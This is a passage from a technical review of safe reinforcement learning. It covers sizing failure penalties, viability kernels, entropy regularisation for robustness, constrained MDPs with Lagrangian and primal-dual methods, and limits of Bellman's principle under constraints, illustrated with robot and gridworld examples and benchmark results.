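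The derivation assumes that doomed trajectories earn the highest possible reward at every step and safe ones the lowest, so the bound will usually be higher than necessary. It is still useful because an agent can observe the range of rewards during training. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm uses the bound to recompute $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It also trains several neural networks to predict the dynamics, and uses them to simulate short stretches of experience in which the agent can fail without consequences.

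$H$ still has to be guessed. Thomas and colleagues used 10 steps throughout, after finding that it worked slightly better than 5. If some failures take 100 steps, a $C$ chosen for 10 is about sixteen times too small. A larger $H$ raises $C$, but it also lengthens the algorithm's simulations, so more prediction error accumulates.

They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earn reward for moving forward. Falling over counts as a violation, or for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the robot falls, and Thomas and colleagues removed it because it implicitly encodes the safety objective. The arithmetic supports them. A bonus of $b$ per step until failure at step $T$ adds up to

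$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the same for every controller, and the second is a failure penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an alive bonus of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 100. Anyone who trains a walking robot with such a bonus is therefore already penalising failure, perhaps without knowing how much.

The new algorithm earned similar or higher returns than the model-free methods it was compared with, averaged over five runs, and committed a fraction of their violations, though the robots still fell during training. The proof concerns an optimal controller, and its version for learned models assumes that the true next state is always among the model's predictions. That version also plans for the worst predicted state, but the algorithm as implemented uses the average because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious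 to explore.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random dynamics. They fix a tolerable failure probability $p$ and call an action tolerable if some controller can follow it with a failure probability below $p$. They assume that after any other action, the system fails within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does. Their condition on $C$ can hold only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, so it needs a gap between tolerable and intolerable risks. Such a gap is possible unless some action carries a risk right at the limit, although the paper states that $q$ can never exceed $p$, which would rule out every penalty. With a tolerable risk of 1%, an intolerable risk of at least 50%, and the other numbers as in the first row of the table, $C$ must exceed 1.24, about twelve times the deterministic figure.

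### Diameter and controllability

In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a "Minmax penalty" for random environments, meant to minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state regardless of the task's rewards.

It depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any controller takes to finish, from any starting state, among controllers that are certain to finish eventually. The controllability, written $\kappa$ here, measures how much the choice of controller affects safety. For each pair of different controllers, take the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. $\kappa$ is the smallest difference recorded for any pair. The penalty has to exceed

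$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest task rewards. (If this is smaller than the worst ordinary reward, the latter sets the penalty instead.)

If the range of rewards includes zero, one controller's task reward can exceed another's by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$. If the controller with the higher task reward fails more often by at least $\kappa$, the extra failures reduce its return by at least $\kappa$ times the penalty. A penalty above the formula's value therefore outweighs any possible gain in task reward.

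The definition of controllability has a flaw, however. Suppose an open grid has no randomness, a goal in the top right corner, and lava somewhere out of the way. One controller goes right and then up, and another goes up and then right. If both avoid the lava from every square, their chances of ending safely are identical everywhere, so $\kappa$ is zero and the penalty is infinite. Yet the paper states that a deterministic task has a controllability of 1. The definition works in the paper's main example, a chain of four states with only two relevant controllers, but most realistic environments will have two controllers that differ in some way that doesn't affect safety.

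The repair is to count only pairs of controllers that differ in safety. Controllability is then 1 in any deterministic task where the choice of controller affects safety. The argument for a sufficient penalty also still holds, as long as it compares the supposedly optimal controller with one that is as safe as possible from every state.

Even the repaired definition can give enormous penalties. If the agent sometimes slips at random, two routes might differ in their chance of failure by only one in a million, and the penalty must be at least a million times the product of the diameter and the range of rewards. It must be this large because the agent has to take the safer route, however slight the difference and however much reward it loses.

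The 2023 paper also claims that the formula is exact, meaning that any smaller penalty makes the optimal controller unsafe for all task rewards. This is too strong, because an agent in a corridor with lava at one end and a reward of 1 at the other will walk to the reward even if there is no penalty for the lava. In a 2024 revision, Nangue Tasse and colleagues use diameter and controllability to bound the penalty from above and below instead of giving an exact value. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P equals NP.

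The diameter helps explain why the problem is hard. On a grid without randomness, a fixed controller that always finishes never visits the same square twice, because it would then repeat the same loop forever. The diameter is therefore the length of the longest route that never revisits a square, and finding that route is a classic NP-hard problem. It is also odd to need this length, because no sensible controller would take that route.

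### Learning the penalty during training

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty without computing the diameter or the controllability. Their agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as its penalty, because these values should already reflect how much reward is at stake over a whole task. The method assumes a controllability of 1 and relies on the value estimates to adapt when the environment is random.

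The penalty adapts through a feedback loop. It lowers the estimated values of risky states, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest values, and the wider gap raises the penalty. Suppose task rewards alone create a gap of $g$, and the agent still fails with probability $a$ from the worst state it visits. The penalty $P$ then settles where $P = g + aP$, at $g/(1-a)$. With a gap of 2 and an unavoidable risk of 25%, it settles at about 2.7. If failure is certain at the next step, $a$ is 1 and the penalty grows by another $g$ each time the agent relearns the state's value. It stops growing only when the agent stops visiting that state.

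The first test was the lava gridworld described earlier, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step. Nangue Tasse and colleagues averaged 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. As expected, the agent kept walking into the lava when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

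They then varied the rate of random actions. Without random actions, a fairly small learned penalty was enough to keep failures consistently low. At higher rates, up to half of all steps, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer route away from the lava. It also failed more often, but no penalty could have prevented all of these failures because the agent started right next to the lava.

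For a harder test they used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that became a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In the task they chose, a simple robot with simulated lidar drives to a series of goals on a flat surface while avoiding obstacles. Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium, offers similar tasks. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that benchmarks of this kind usually set only a budget for expected cost, which permits occasional failures. In earlier work that budget was often as high as 25. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can avoid failure entirely.

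Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task stricter by ending the episode with a reward of −1 after any collision and setting the constrained methods' cost limit to zero. They compared standard trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which has no special treatment of safety, with two constrained methods and with TRPO using the learned penalty. Each method had ten runs, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Standard TRPO and the constrained methods reached similar, relatively high returns but kept colliding with obstacles. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, and the robot still reached its goals, though with a lower return.

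This is good evidence that a penalty of 1 was far too small for the task, but weaker evidence about the theory, which assumes that the task ends when the robot reaches a goal. Here the robot gets a new goal instead. In another task, with one large obstacle and five runs per setting, the rate of random actions made little difference to failures or returns. The approach applies only to failures that end the task, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that it produces very risk-averse behaviour.

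*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the method more simply, as a change to the rewards that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The penalty is still the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. An engineer who has no idea of the time to failure could reasonably start with this penalty, but it is a heuristic and lacks the formula's guarantee.

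### Why not choose a huge penalty?

In a deterministic system with exact value functions, an engineer could set the failure penalty to a very large number, such as a billion. Massiani and colleagues nevertheless expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be best in practice.

One reason is that a large penalty can make values inside the kernel harder to approximate accurately. When the satellite earns reward near height 10, these values lie between 0 and 2.5, while the failure penalty is 111. An approximation error of 1% of the full range is more than 1, which can hide most of the differences in value that the controller needs to do its task. In the last row of the table above, values inside the kernel are at most 100 and the equivalent penalty is about 15,000, so a 1% error is larger than every task value. A neural network also uses the same parameters for many states, so very low values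 outside the kernel can lower its estimates for safe states nearby.

In classical optimization too, a very large penalty makes a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the calculation cause large errors in the answer. Augmented Lagrangian methods avoid this by adjusting the penalty step by step, keeping it as small as the required accuracy allows.

Large penalties also discourage exploration. An agent that receives a very large penalty early in training may avoid a whole region, including safe states it needs to pass through. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand instead of computing it, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. Fewer violations can justify slower learning if failures during training damage a real robot, but may not in simulation, where failures are harmless.

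Too small a penalty is also a problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same dilemma for agents with a cost budget, where penalty methods give either overly cautious controllers or persistent violations unless carefully tuned.

Doubling the penalty until failures stop is probably more sensible than raising it in small steps. The threshold can be uncertain by orders of magnitude, and doubling overshoots the smallest penalty that works by at most a factor of two. Small steps can also be misleading, as they would be for the shelf robot. If training episodes are too short for the slowest failures to occur, those failures never appear in the data, and the search can end too early.

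### Penalising failure earlier

Applying the penalty earlier is often better than enlarging it. If one doomed state always leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. Discounting then shrinks the penalty less, so the required size falls exponentially.

Applying the penalty earlier lowers the threshold for the robot on the shelf. If the fall lasts 5 time units and the penalty applies when the robot hits the floor, the threshold is about 295. If the penalty applies when the robot crosses the edge, and the robot still collects the reward for falling, the threshold is just under 2. If the episode also ends at the edge, so that there is no reward for falling, a penalty of 1 is enough. The bound of Thomas and colleagues also drops when failure is detected sooner. Detecting failure 100 steps after the fatal action instead of 500 lowers $C$ from 151 to 1.7.

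Yang, Wang and colleagues apply a related idea to agents with a cost budget. Their method, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, includes a pre-emptive penalty, because methods that respond only after a violation may overshoot and oscillate.

Early penalties require some knowledge of where the point of no return lies, though not of the whole kernel. For a walking robot, an engineer might know that it never recovers from a lean of more than 60 degrees, and could penalise that lean instead of the impact with the ground. A line drawn too early penalises states that are still viable and so changes the constrained problem itself. For the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, an engineer who underestimated the brakes by half would put the penalty 80 m from the wall instead of 40 m, and the best controller would then give up speed it could safely have kept.

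## Does an optimal safe controller keep a distance from danger?

A failure penalty above the threshold does not affect values inside the viability kernel, so it does not keep the optimal controller away from the kernel's edge. If the reward is slightly higher at the edge, the controller goes there. This is harmless as long as the model is exact. A car at 20 m/s that starts to brake at 5 m/s² exactly 40 m from a wall stops just in time. But if its brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s², it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

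Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, found this problem in controllers for chemical and biochemical processes. Without a margin, their controller satisfied its constraints only about half the time under noise. This is roughly what we should expect when a controller steers a process exactly to a limit, because noise is about as likely to push the process over the limit as back inside it. They therefore tighten each constraint by an amount called a back-off, which they adjust until simulations show few enough violations.

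### Cliff walking

The standard illustration is cliff walking, a gridworld from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The best route takes 13 moves. It goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, and an agent that follows it exactly never falls.

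While it learns, however, the agent takes a random action one step in ten. On each square beside the cliff, it has a 1 in 40 chance of stepping over the edge. Over ten such squares, the expected penalty is more than 20. Walking one row higher takes only two extra moves, and a single random step from there cannot take the agent over the edge.

Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, learn different routes here. Both estimate $Q(x,u)$, the return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and then continuing. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next:

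$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(x',u'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action in the next state $x'$, whatever the agent does there. Random steps therefore never lower the values of the squares beside the cliff, and the algorithm learns the 13-move route. SARSA uses the action that the agent takes next, which is sometimes a random step over the edge. This lowers those values, so SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During training, SARSA collects more reward because the Q-learning agent keeps falling. If the random steps gradually stop, both algorithms converge to the route along the edge.

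So SARSA keeps its distance from danger only as long as there is noise in training. A larger penalty, even a million instead of 100, would not change the route Q-learning learns, because an agent that follows that route exactly never incurs the penalty.

### Designing for the worst case

One remedy is to put the disturbances into the model. The next state then depends on a disturbance $d_t$ as well as on the action:

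$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), \qquad d_t \in D$$

The robust kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure whatever disturbances from $D$ occur. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this definition and stresses that the guarantee holds only for disturbances inside $D$. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) defines the same set using a game in which an opponent always picks the most harmful disturbance.

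If the car's braking deceleration may be anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the robust kernel requires a distance of $v^2/8$ instead of $v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, that is 50 m instead of 40 m. The optimal controller may still drive along the edge of this smaller kernel, but the edge now includes a margin for weak brakes.

In cliff walking, the choice of $D$ can determine whether a safe route exists. Suppose that after any move, a gust may push the agent down by one square. The row along the cliff's edge is then unsafe, but the agent can safely use the next row up because it can climb back after a gust. The best robust controller uses that row and needs 15 moves if no gust comes. Now suppose that a gust can push the agent down by two squares. The robust kernel then contains only a few squares above the ends of the cliff, so there is no safe route across. This holds even if gusts are extremely rare, since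 a worst-case design has to allow for one at every step.

In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) compared the two kinds of kernel on miniature race cars, about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide. They represented positions by grid points 4 cm apart and treated the resulting rounding error as the disturbance. In simulation, the average lap took 8.57 seconds with the ordinary kernel and 8.60 with the robust one. The robust controller braked earlier before curves but left them faster, so it was only slightly slower overall.

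On the real cars, the median lap took 8.86 seconds with the ordinary kernel and 8.94 seconds with the robust one. Each controller drove for 200 seconds, or 10,000 time steps. The car came too close to the track's boundary in 42 steps with the ordinary kernel and 46 with the robust one, so the extra margin did not reduce violations. Liniger and Lygeros attribute the violations mainly to differences between the real car and the model, while the robust kernel allowed only for rounding errors.

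They also simulated two tracks with obstacles. On one, the robust car was 2% slower. On the other, the ordinary controller found a way through, but the robust kernel was empty, partly because the planning model did not let the car stop.

Engineers can make a worst-case design less restrictive by measuring the disturbances instead of fixing $D$ in advance. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) does this for a drone by updating the disturbance model and the safe sets during flight, so the learning algorithm can try more actions.

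### Rewarding a choice of actions

Entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness in algorithms such as soft actor-critic, needs no model of the disturbances. Its usual purpose is to make agents explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues argue that together with a safety constraint, it also keeps the controller away from the edge of the kernel. They study the problem

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(x_t,u_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x_t))\big)\Big]$$

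where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the controller's choice of action, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts. Entropy is zero if the controller always takes the same action in that state, and $\ln n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions.

A safe controller can only choose among the actions that keep the system in the kernel. In the middle of a grid it has four, so it can earn an entropy bonus of up to $\alpha \ln 4 = 1.39\alpha$ per step. Beside a cliff it has three, and the limit is $\alpha \ln 3 = 1.10\alpha$. On a narrow ledge with only one safe action, the bonus is zero. The controller therefore loses some bonus by going near the cliff, which makes moves towards the cliff less attractive from further away too. It doesn't rule these moves out, because doing so would also reduce its entropy.

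*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Badri-Spröwitz, 2018) introduced the idea of measuring a state's robustness by its number of safe actions. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory can be misleading, because an action that leads to a state with almost no safe actions still adds to the count and can make the state before it look more robust. The entropy bonus avoids this problem because the controller gets a bonus for an action only if it uses that action, and so reaches the state it leads to.

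Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues computed the optimal controllers for a small version of cliff walking. At higher temperatures, the most likely route ran further from the cliff and took longer. When entropy was the only reward, an agent that started on the left retreated to the top left corner and did not cross.

They also proved that raising the temperature never lowers the total discounted entropy of the best safe controller. If it did, the best controller at the higher temperature would need a higher return to make up for its lower entropy. But entropy has less weight at the lower temperature, so this controller would also outperform the best one there, which is a contradiction. A similar comparison shows that the return never rises with temperature.

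### Penalties that are no longer exact

All of this assumes that the controller can use only safe actions. In practice, engineers usually have to replace that constraint with a failure penalty, which is exact above a finite threshold when there is no entropy bonus. With the bonus, no finite penalty is exact, because the optimal controller never rules out a fatal action entirely. It chooses actions with probabilities

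$$\pi(u\,|\,x) \propto e^{\,q(x,u)/\alpha}$$

where $q(x,u)$ is the value of an action including penalties and future entropy. If a fatal action is worth 10 less than a safe one, it is about 22,000 times less likely at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times less likely at a temperature of 10. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature.

A finite penalty is still enough if the deployed controller always takes the most likely action. As the penalty grows, the values of fatal actions fall without limit while those of safe actions stay above a fixed bound, so fatal actions become less likely. With four actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least a quarter, so it must be safe once every fatal action has a probability below a quarter.

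These proofs show that a higher temperature increases entropy and that the most likely action is safe in a system without noise, but they do not cover disturbances. It plausibly follows that this action also leaves room for errors, but Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues support this only with experiments. Their measure of robustness, total entropy, is not useful for the controller they recommend, because a controller that always takes the most likely action normally has zero entropy. Earlier proofs that entropy regularisation brings robustness are about keeping the return high when rewards or dynamics change, which is different from avoiding failure.

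### The pendulum and the hopper

The experiments used soft actor-critic on two simulated robots. The pendulum is the one described earlier, with a target lean of 40° that its motor cannot hold and a penalty of 90 for passing 90°. The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright, with a penalty of 500 for falling into an unhealthy posture. (The paper's list of settings gives 300 instead.)

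For each temperature, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues trained 25 controllers without added noise. They then tested each one for 100 episodes, taking its most likely action at every step and adding a random error to it. The table gives the average share of episodes without failure. At a noise level of 2 for the pendulum or 1 for the hopper, the error can be as large as the strongest action available.

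| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1 | Pendulum, noise 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The effect is large. At higher temperatures, the pendulum earns less reward because it stands more upright, further from the point of no return.

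The hopper's results are harder to interpret. Its return also fell as the temperature rose, because it moved more slowly, and some controllers trained at high temperatures stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. The table counts standing still as success, so part of the apparent robustness comes from controllers that don't perform the task. The results also varied widely between training runs. At the highest temperature, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, which Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues attribute to training runs that found poor solutions.

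The errors in these tests were also independent from one step to the next, so they partly cancelled out. The tests did not include errors that push in the same direction every time, such as those from a steady wind or a worn motor. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a bonus for visiting varied states, instead of for taking varied actions, improves robustness to structured disturbances, which standard robust methods often neglect.

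### When the safe route is narrow

Maximizing entropy can also make a controller choose the worse option. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two options. The first leads to a state where a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. The second leads to a state where every action loses 1. A precise controller should take the first option and earn 1. But at a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus makes the first state worth about −0.6 and the second about −0.3, so soft actor-critic learns to take the second option.

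The same thing happened with a simulated vehicle that had to follow a path at high speed. When it was about to leave the path, only a narrow range of steering and braking would bring it back. Further off the path, many actions were about equally bad, so the entropy bonus was high, and soft actor-critic steered further away. Proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that does not maximise entropy in this way, learned to brake and return. It also did better than soft actor-critic with a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better on three other tasks, including the hopper, so the hopper may be an unusually favourable test of entropy regularisation.

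Both sets of results fit the same mechanism, in which the bonus favours states where many actions have similar values, even if those values are low. Inside the kernel, this keeps the controller away from states where most actions lead to failure. Every action outside the kernel ends in failure, so an agent there can choose almost at random and collect nearly the full bonus until it fails. The failure penalty therefore has to outweigh that bonus as well as any ordinary reward collected before failure. Even a sufficient penalty doesn't make a narrow safe route attractive if the agent can stand still instead.

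Zhang and colleagues tried switching off the entropy bonus where it was misleading. They trained a second value function without the bonus and used it wherever the two functions differed greatly, which largely corrected the behavior of the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not propose this as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two functions across all possible actions is unrealistic for systems with many dimensions.

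## What changes when a small risk of failure is allowed?

When noise can push a system into failure whatever the controller does, a designer has to accept some risk. The designer then usually looks for the controller with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a limit. This makes failure penalties much less convenient, because a penalty of the right size no longer guarantees a safe controller, and the best action in a state can depend on where the system started.

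The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with its budget on expected cost. It owes much of its theory to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of controller $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \eta$$

If the cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 at all other times, $C$ is the discounted risk of failure.

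### A price for risk

The classic way to handle a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The Lagrangian of the problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - \eta\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\eta$ is the same for every controller, so maximising $L$ means maximising $J - \lambda C$. This is just the penalised problem, with $\lambda$ as the penalty.

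For any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of $L$ is at least the constrained optimum, because the penalty term does not lower $L$ for a controller that satisfies $C(\pi) \le \eta$. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Strong duality means that the lowest upper bound equals the constrained optimum, so the "duality gap" is zero.

Strong duality holds for CMDPs under mild conditions. Imagine plotting every controller as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Given two controllers, we can toss a coin before the start to decide which one to use, and by weighting the coin we can reach any point on the line between them. The attainable points therefore form a convex region, and the right price is the slope of its upper edge at the budget $\eta$. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based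 Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, prove strong duality this way. Their proof needs Slater's condition, which requires some controller to stay strictly below the budget. (The paper states the condition with the sign reversed, so that a controller only has to meet a looser budget, which is true of any feasible problem.)

With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP can also be written as a linear program whose unknowns are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman shows that this program and its dual have the same optimal value under appropriate conditions.

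### When every probability scores the same

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show that strong duality guarantees little. A system starts in a safe state with two actions. Waiting keeps it there and earns no reward, while gambling earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget for discounted risk is 0.01.

Let $\theta$ be the probability of gambling. Massiani and colleagues treat the gamble as a single choice, so the return and the discounted risk are both $0.1\,\theta$. The best controller within the budget gambles with probability 0.1.

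Now suppose that we drop the budget and charge a penalty $p$ one step after the failure. The penalised return is

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

It is best to always gamble if $p$ is below 10 and never to gamble if it is above 10. Gambling with probability 0.1 is optimal only when $p$ is exactly 10, but then every probability from 0 to 1 scores zero. So although the duality gap is zero, an algorithm that maximises the penalised return could produce a controller that always gambles, at ten times the permitted risk, or one that never gambles and leaves the budget unused. This problem disappears when the budget is zero, because any penalty above 10 makes waiting the only optimal choice.

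The same thing happens in larger problems. Deterministic controllers give the corners of the region of attainable points, and the risk budget usually falls between two corners. With the right penalty on failure, every point on the edge between those corners has the same penalised return. The constrained optimum is a random mixture of the two corner controllers, but solving the penalised problem doesn't determine the correct mixture.

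If the choice recurs at every step until the system fails, the discounted risk becomes

$$\frac{\gamma\,\theta}{1-\gamma\,(1-\theta)}$$

and the permitted probability is 1/11 per step. Such a controller is certain to fail eventually, on average at the eleventh choice. Another controller could toss a single coin at the start, gamble at once with probability 0.1, and otherwise wait forever. Its return and discounted risk are also 0.01, but it fails in only one run out of ten. The CMDP treats these two controllers as equally good, which most engineers would not.

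More generally, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how many times they randomise along any trajectory. A policy with fixed probabilities in each state, by contrast, may randomise infinitely often.

### Searching for the price

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so most algorithms learn it together with the controller. These primal-dual methods alternate between two steps. They improve the controller on $J - \lambda C$, then adjust the price:

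$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(C(\pi) - \eta)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size. The price rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under.

The gambling example shows what can go wrong if the algorithm finds the best controller for the current price before each adjustment. Below the critical price, the controller always gambles, and its risk exceeds the budget by 0.09. Above it, the controller never gambles, and its risk is 0.01 under the budget. The price therefore rises nine times as fast as it falls, and the controller gambles in about one iteration out of ten. The average risk over training matches the budget, but the final controller either always gambles or never does.

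Neural networks change more gradually, but they oscillate for a similar reason. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, explain that the penalty weight drops once the controller is within the budget, so the reward dominates again and pushes the controller back over it. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same problem as a lag, in which the penalty weight responds late to a violation and stays high after it ends.

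An older remedy is to subtract $\frac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$, where $\omega$ is a small constant, from the objective that the multiplier $\lambda$ maximizes. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that the final controller converges, not only the average over training. The best multiplier is then $(C-\eta)/\omega$ when $C$ exceeds the limit $\eta$ and zero otherwise. This introduces a small bias, because the multiplier is positive only if the controller exceeds the limit. In the gambling example with $\omega = 0.001$, the tie disappears and the unique solution is to gamble with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1.

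Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which dates from 2017, takes a different approach. Instead of learning a price slowly, it solves a small constrained problem at every update. It uses the "advantage" $A^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how much more reward or cost an action leads to than the current controller's average in that state. The new controller $\pi'$ should have the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies

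$$C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le \eta$$

The left-hand side estimates the new controller's cost, and would be exact if the expectation used the states that the new controller visits. Those states are unknown until it runs, so CPO uses the states that the old controller visited and allows only small changes to the controller, which keeps the visited states similar. Each update takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to approximation errors.

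CPO often exceeds its cost limit in practice. Liu and colleagues trained it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, and its average cost was above that on six of them. However, they gave every method the same one to three million steps of experience, and CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended.

Two algorithms from 2026 try to damp the oscillations without CPO's computationally heavy updates. CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, adds an extra term to the penalty weight whenever the controller is over budget. If $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget and $\nabla g$ is its gradient with respect to the controller's parameters, the shortest step back to the budget has length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. The extra term is therefore proportional to $g/\|\nabla g\|^2$, which makes the correction stronger when the cost is less sensitive to the parameters. The term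 vanishes once the controller is within budget, so the solutions of the original problem don't change.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was within the limit on all nine. PPO-Lag, a standard primal-dual method, exceeded the limit on four tasks and earned less reward than CSPO on eight. On the cheetah task, however, an older algorithm called FOCOPS earned a reward of 2,871 while staying within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

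Liu and colleagues instead sample a few actions near the controller's preferred action and use a learned estimate of future cost to look for a safer one. If they find one, they pull the controller towards it during training. This pull has its own multiplier, which grows whenever a correction is needed and never shrinks. The table compares their method on four of the eight tasks with SAC-Lag, which combines soft actor-critic with an ordinary learned Lagrange multiplier.

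| Task | SAC-Lag: return | SAC-Lag: cost | SAC-SGPC: return | SAC-SGPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,322 | 195 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Walker | 921 | 27 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Point robot, goals | 20.6 | 21 | 25.6 | 13 |
| Car, goals | 34.8 | 26 | 31.8 | 13 |

The new method kept the average cost within the limit on all eight tasks, and often far below it. Its multiplier probably contributes to this, because it never falls and so cannot return to the value that would use exactly the available budget after rising past it. Costs also varied widely around the averages. In the point robot task, the standard deviation was 17, so some episodes almost certainly exceeded the limit of 25.

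### When the best action depends on the start

In an ordinary decision process, the best action in a state does not depend on how the system got there. This is Bellman's principle, and it is why one value function can guide a controller from any state. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail when expected behaviour is constrained.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example, in which the expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state $x$, the system has an even chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the controller chooses between two other regions. One earns 10 dollars per step and meets the constraint. The other earns 20 dollars per step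 but spends 10% of its time in bad states.

If the system starts at $x$, choosing the 20-dollar region gives an expected share of $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 15\%$, which is above the limit, so the controller has to choose the 10-dollar region. If it starts at $y$, the 20-dollar region is allowed, because 10% is below the limit. The best action at $y$ thus depends on a bad outcome that can no longer happen once the system is there.

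Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The unlucky region uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points allowed. That leaves 2.5 points for $y$, which the system reaches half the time, so the limit at $y$ is 5%. Under this tighter limit, the 10-dollar region is the right choice.

They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example where the adjusted limit leads to an absurd result. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation, and has a tiny chance, say 1%, of winning the lottery. Without a win, a sensible life means being broke 20% of the time. Being permanently broke after a win would raise the average only to 20.8%, so the constraint allows the winner to squander everything.

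A robot allowed to fail in 1% of runs has the same problem. A situation that arises once in a thousand runs can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk of failure. If the 1% limit leaves room for that and failing earns slightly more reward, the optimal controller will fail every time the situation arises.

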